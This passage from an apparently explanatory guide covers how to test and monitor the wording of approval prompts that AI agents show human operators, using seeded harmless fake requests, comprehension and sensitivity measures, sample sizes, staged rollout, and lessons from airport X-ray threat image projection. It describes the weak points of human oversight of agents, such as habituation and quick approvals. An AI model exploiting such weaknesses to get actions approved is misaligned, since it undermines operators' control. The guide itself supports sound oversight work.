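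The limit on critical confusions may matter more than the overall score. For an approval request, a critical confusion would be believing that a held payment has already gone out, or that "Deny" cancels the whole task when it refuses only one step. The wording would fail if three people in a group of 50 gave such answers.

A fixed sentence needs only one test of this kind. If a language model writes part of the message, the designer has to test a sample of what it writes. The sample must include unusual or complicated cases, because a template that works for a late delivery may produce a confusing sentence about a split invoice.

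### Comparing wordings that give the same facts

If a new wording mentions that a bank account was added today and the old one doesn't, any improvement could come from the added fact rather than the phrasing. The four-screen study avoided this problem in its main comparison, where the full log and the consequence screen gave the same facts. A designer who wants to know whether an extra fact helps should test it separately, by adding it to one wording and changing nothing else.

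A test should assign wordings at random. Randomizing by operator, or by team if colleagues discuss their alerts, is safer than randomizing by message. In the hospital trial of flu vaccine alerts, nurses saw both versions, so what they learned from one could affect how they responded to the other.

The designer should also choose the main measure and the number of participants before collecting data. With six or seven measures, one may well favour the new wording by chance. Hossain and colleagues did not register their analyses in advance and therefore describe them as exploratory.

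### How each measure can mislead

The unsafe approval rate is the most direct measure of safety, but a wording that frightened people into refusing everything would score a perfect 0%. The table uses two real screens and two invented cases to show this problem.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.6 |
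| Consequence screen | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.8 |
| Full log with an alarming heading (invented) | 15.0% | 71.5% | 1.6 |
| Any screen, if people refuse everything (invented) | 0% | 0% | None |

People who see the alarming heading are no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones than people who see the plain log. They only refuse more readily. In the earlier example of 200 harmless alerts a day, an operator would block 57 of them with the alarming heading and 25 with the plain log. A test that counted only unsafe approvals would miss this and rank the alarming heading above the consequence screen.

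The legitimate approval rate has the opposite weakness, since someone who approves everything scores 100%. The two rates only make sense together, and sensitivity combines them into one number. A lower threshold for refusing can still be worthwhile for irreversible deletions, where a company may accept more needless refusals in return for fewer disasters, but it should make that choice knowingly.

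Sensitivity scores can also mislead, because the usual formula assumes that the evidence varies equally for harmful and harmless cases. In *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, Buser (2023) explains that X-ray images don't fit this assumption, because bags with a threat vary more than bags without one. When the assumption fails, a change in threshold alone can look like a change in ability. Buser used an adjusted measure that allows for the unequal spread. Nobody has established which version suits agent requests, so testers should always report both approval rates alongside any sensitivity score.

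Quick decisions and low workload scores can mean that people aren't reading the alert. In the four-screen study, the plain prompt had the shortest decision time and the lowest workload score, but also the most unsafe approvals. Volunteers who saw it answered 57% of comprehension questions correctly, compared with 82% for the consequence screen. A shorter decision time counts in a wording's favour only if people approve no more harmful requests than before.

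The calibration of a reviewer's confidence is the hardest measure to interpret. Hossain and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the result, counting a right decision as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A lower score is better. The score was 0.164 for the full log and 0.143 for the consequence screen, but most of that gain comes from people being right more often. A reviewer who was right 77.5% of the time and always stated 77.5% confidence would score 0.174, and one who did the same at 80.8% would score 0.155, even though constant confidence gives no information about which decisions to check again.

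Checking whether people feel less sure when they are wrong is more useful than measuring their average confidence, which would have hidden a problem that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found in their new interface. People using the standard log were less sure when they were wrong, but people using the new interface were not.

### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose a designer wants to confirm that the consequence screen really does reduce unsafe approvals from 32.5% to 24.2%. The usual formula for comparing two shares is:

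> n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here, n is the number of decisions for each wording, and p₁ and p₂ are the two unsafe approval rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Using the exact counts, 39 and 29 out of 120:

> n = 7.84 × (0.2194 + 0.1833) ÷ 0.0833² ≈ 455

The formula assumes that decisions are independent, but a reviewer who is careless once is likely to be careless again. If each person makes m decisions and any two by the same person have a correlation of ρ, the designer has to multiply the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With six harmful requests per person and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 2. Each wording then needs 910 decisions, or about 150 people. The four-screen study had 20, so its uncertain result is unsurprising.

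The correlation is a guess until someone measures it in a pilot. If it is 0.05, the test would need about 95 people per wording, and if it is 0.4, about 230. Giving each person more harmful requests helps less than it might seem. With 20 each and a correlation of 0.2, the test would still need about 110 people per wording.

Larger effects are much easier to detect. Unsafe approvals fell from 55.0% with the plain prompt to 24.2% with the consequence screen. About 12 people per wording would be enough to detect a difference that big, though the formula is rough for such small groups. A company with 30 operators can therefore find out whether adding the missing facts helps, but it probably can't tell which of two good sentences is better.

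The designer also has to show that legitimate work doesn't suffer. Ruling out a drop of more than five percentage points from 87.5% takes about 540 independent decisions on legitimate requests for each wording, assuming the two wordings truly perform equally. With six such decisions per person and the same correlation, that would take 180 people. A realistic session includes many more legitimate requests than harmful ones, so the 150 people already recruited would normally be enough.

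### Long sessions with realistic repetition

Half of the requests in the four-screen study were harmful. People are more likely to miss a danger when dangers are rare, so such a test makes a wording look more effective than it would be if harmful requests were rare.

Making harmful requests rarer lengthens the test. If 3% of requests are harmful, each person has to judge 200 requests to see six harmful ones. At the consequence screen's median of 33 seconds per decision, that takes 1 hour 50 minutes, which can be split into several shorter sessions over a week. The harmless requests should repeat as they do at work, with thirty small freight surcharges before the large one. Participants should also have a task of their own to finish, as Anthropic's testers did.

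The pace of a test session matters as well as its length. In a four-month field study that Buser describes, airport screeners examined X-ray images for up to an hour at a time. They detected fewer threats later in a session only if they had to judge many images per minute. In a laboratory experiment, screeners' ability to distinguish threats from harmless items held steady for a full hour, with or without breaks, but their threshold for reporting a threat shifted. A designer who tests a wording at a slow pace could therefore miss a decline that would appear when operators are busy.

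Nuclear power has the most developed practice for this kind of test. NUREG-0711 is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide to reviewing how a plant designs its control room around its operators. It calls for a validation in which representative crews use the complete control room in a simulator, during normal running, equipment failures and accidents. The plant's developer defines the measures beforehand and separates those that decide whether the design passes from those that only help explain a result. If a crew fails a pass-or-fail measure, the developer must find and resolve the cause before the design can pass.

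Under NUREG-0711, a criterion can come from a safety requirement, performance with an existing design, norms for similar systems, or expert judgement, so there is no single pass mark. For the invoice agent, a safety requirement might be that no operator approves a payment above £10,000 without a second approver. A criterion based on the existing wording might be that unsafe approvals don't rise and legitimate approvals fall by no more than five percentage points. An agent's wording will seldom justify a full simulator, but a company can still follow the rule of setting criteria before testing, which makes a disappointing result harder to explain away.

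### What airports have learned from false threats

Participants in any simulation know that someone is watching and that nothing real is at stake. A seeded test avoids some of this by putting known dangerous cases into people's ordinary work. Airports have done this the longest, using a technology called threat image projection. The software occasionally inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. When the screener presses the button to report a suspected item, the system immediately shows whether the software had inserted it. If so, the screener examines the bag again without it.

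The largest analysis, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, covers about 1.2 million false threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system added a false threat to 2.9% of bags, within the usual range of 1% to 4%.

Buser and colleagues checked whether the scores reflect real ability by comparing them with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners with better seeded scores did better in the covert tests. The average pass rate was 79%. Starting from that rate, a seeded score one standard deviation higher corresponds to a pass rate of about 85%. But screeners detected a larger share of the false threats than of the real items, so a seeded score of 90% doesn't mean that someone would catch 90% of real threats.

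Unrealistic images explain part of the gap. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 projected threat images. About a third looked artificial or showed an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), the same researchers found that threats lying at an odd angle to everything around them raised the detection rate by only about one percentage point. Leaving out images of uncluttered bags, where a real attacker would be unlikely to hide anything, lowered the rate by about 10 points.

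Operators can recognize a seeded agent request by similar flaws. The supplier may be missing from the ledger, or the log may contain no steps that could have led to the request. An operator who learns to spot these flaws will score well without getting better at spotting fraud. The designer should build seeds from past incidents and near misses, put some of them in complicated tasks, and replace those that nearly everyone catches.

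### Whether seeding makes people more alert

The US Transportation Security Administration's page *Threat Image Projection* says one purpose of the technology is to keep officers focused. Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats* offers some support for this. In simulated video surveillance, people missed about 45% of threats when only two occurred in two hours, and 25% when threats were more frequent.

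However, people may catch more dangers only because they become more willing to report them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) tested seeding, which adds images known to contain a target, as a way to help radiologists find tumours. The participants, who were not radiologists, searched images for a target that appeared in 4% of cases. Seeding raised that share to 44%. With more realistic images, people found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, stayed about the same. The study compared seeding with a system that used the same effort to have two people read every image, so it did not measure the effect of seeding alone.

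*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports a similar pattern in earlier research. Of seven attempts to help people find rare targets, only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and these also increased false alarms. Chen and Howe note that the effect of a burst fades within a few dozen images. They also cite a finding that frequent water bottles did not help people find rare guns, while frequent tools did help them find a rare tool. Seeding fake payments may therefore do little to help an operator notice data leaks.

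The seeds themselves can change operators' behaviour. Adding six seeds a day to the earlier example of 209 daily alerts would raise the share worth acting on from 4.3% to 7%. Operators might respond to more alerts for that reason alone, so both wordings in a test need the same seeding rate.

### How often to seed

The right rate depends on whether the aim is to judge a wording or a person. Buser and colleagues measured the reliability of screeners' scores, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in ability. When the false threats were hard enough, about 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for comparing groups. Scores with consequences for an individual should have a reliability of at least 0.8, which took 159 to 324 false threats per screener in half a year. The number needed rose over the four years as average scores approached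 90% and left little room for screeners to differ.

At a seeding rate of 3%, an operator with 209 alerts a day would see 100 seeds in about 16 working days. With the more accurate monitor, which raises 19 alerts a day, it would take about 175. Few companies could fairly score individual operators at that pace, but ten operators together would see 100 seeds in under four weeks, which is enough to estimate the team's catch rate to within roughly 10 percentage points. A rate of 1% to 4% is a sensible starting point for agents, although it comes from airport practice and no one has tested which rate is best for approval requests.

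### What seeded tests cost in trust

Seeding deceives people at work, even when they have agreed to it, and their scores can affect their jobs. European rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports attach rewards or penalties to the results. In *Airport security contradictions*, Bassetti (2017) uses an ethnography of an Italian airport to show how a change in the use of threat image projection could increase workers' resistance. Operators who resent a test may look for ways to recognise seeds, and recognising them would invalidate the results.

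The company can reduce the deception, without revealing any particular seed, by telling operators in advance that seeds exist, why they are used, and who will see the results. The screeners in the four-year study knew about the monitoring. Chen and Howe also told their participants, because no hospital could deceive its radiologists. When seeds are used to test a wording, the company can report results only by team, which removes most of the threat to individuals.

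Seeds must also be harmless, like the planted commands in Anthropic's experiment. For payments, the software needs to reveal the seed before an operator phones a real supplier about an invented bank account.

The feedback needs careful wording of its own. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no false threat. In the same way, an operator who refuses a request and reads "This was not a test" could take it to mean that the request was harmless. A clearer message would be:

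> This request is real. The payment is still blocked, and someone needs to find out whether the bank account belongs to the supplier.

### Releasing the wording in stages

Before operators see a new wording, the software should generate it for a few hundred real cases so that the designer can read the alerts and correct missing names or wrong amounts. Next, a random tenth of operators can receive it, then half, while the rest keep the old wording. After that, everyone can have it except a small group that keeps the old wording for several more months. Without that group, the designer couldn't tell whether a change in behaviour came from the wording or from a new version of the agent. The designer should decide in advance what would stop the release, such as more approvals of seeded requests or a drop of more than five percentage points in the approval rate for legitimate requests.

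The log needs to record more than clicks:

| What to log | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact text, its version and the records behind it | A model may write a different sentence each time |
| When the message appeared, when the operator opened it and when they decided | Waiting time and reading time are different |
| Which evidence the operator opened | It shows whether people check before deciding |
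| The decision, or the lack of one by the deadline | An unanswered request may need better wording or fewer rivals |
| How many other alerts were waiting | A busy queue can make a good wording look bad |
| New "always allow" rules | They remove decisions from the approval rate |
| What investigators later found, including for a random sample of approved requests | Otherwise, nobody would notice most unsafe approvals |

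### Signs that a wording is wearing out

The clearest sign that a wording is becoming less effective is that, over several months, operators catch a smaller share of planted test problems of the same difficulty. A single bad month may be chance, since the catch rate for 100 planted problems can easily vary by several percentage points.

Other signs appear sooner but have innocent explanations. Decision times may fall well below the time needed to read the message. The flag for invoice 4471 takes about 24 seconds to read, so a median of four seconds would mean that most people are skipping most of it. They may have learned where the important figure is, or stopped looking. Operators may also open the evidence less often, approve requests in quick batches, or take no longer over an unusual request than over a routine one. They have probably become more efficient if they still catch as many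 seeds as before, but a drop in catches points to habituation or alarm fatigue.

When operators stop paying attention to an alert, the designer may not need to reword it. If most of the requests behind it were harmless, the designer should first remove the unnecessary ones. If most were worth reading, the designer can put the detail that varies between requests first and restart testing with a comprehension test.
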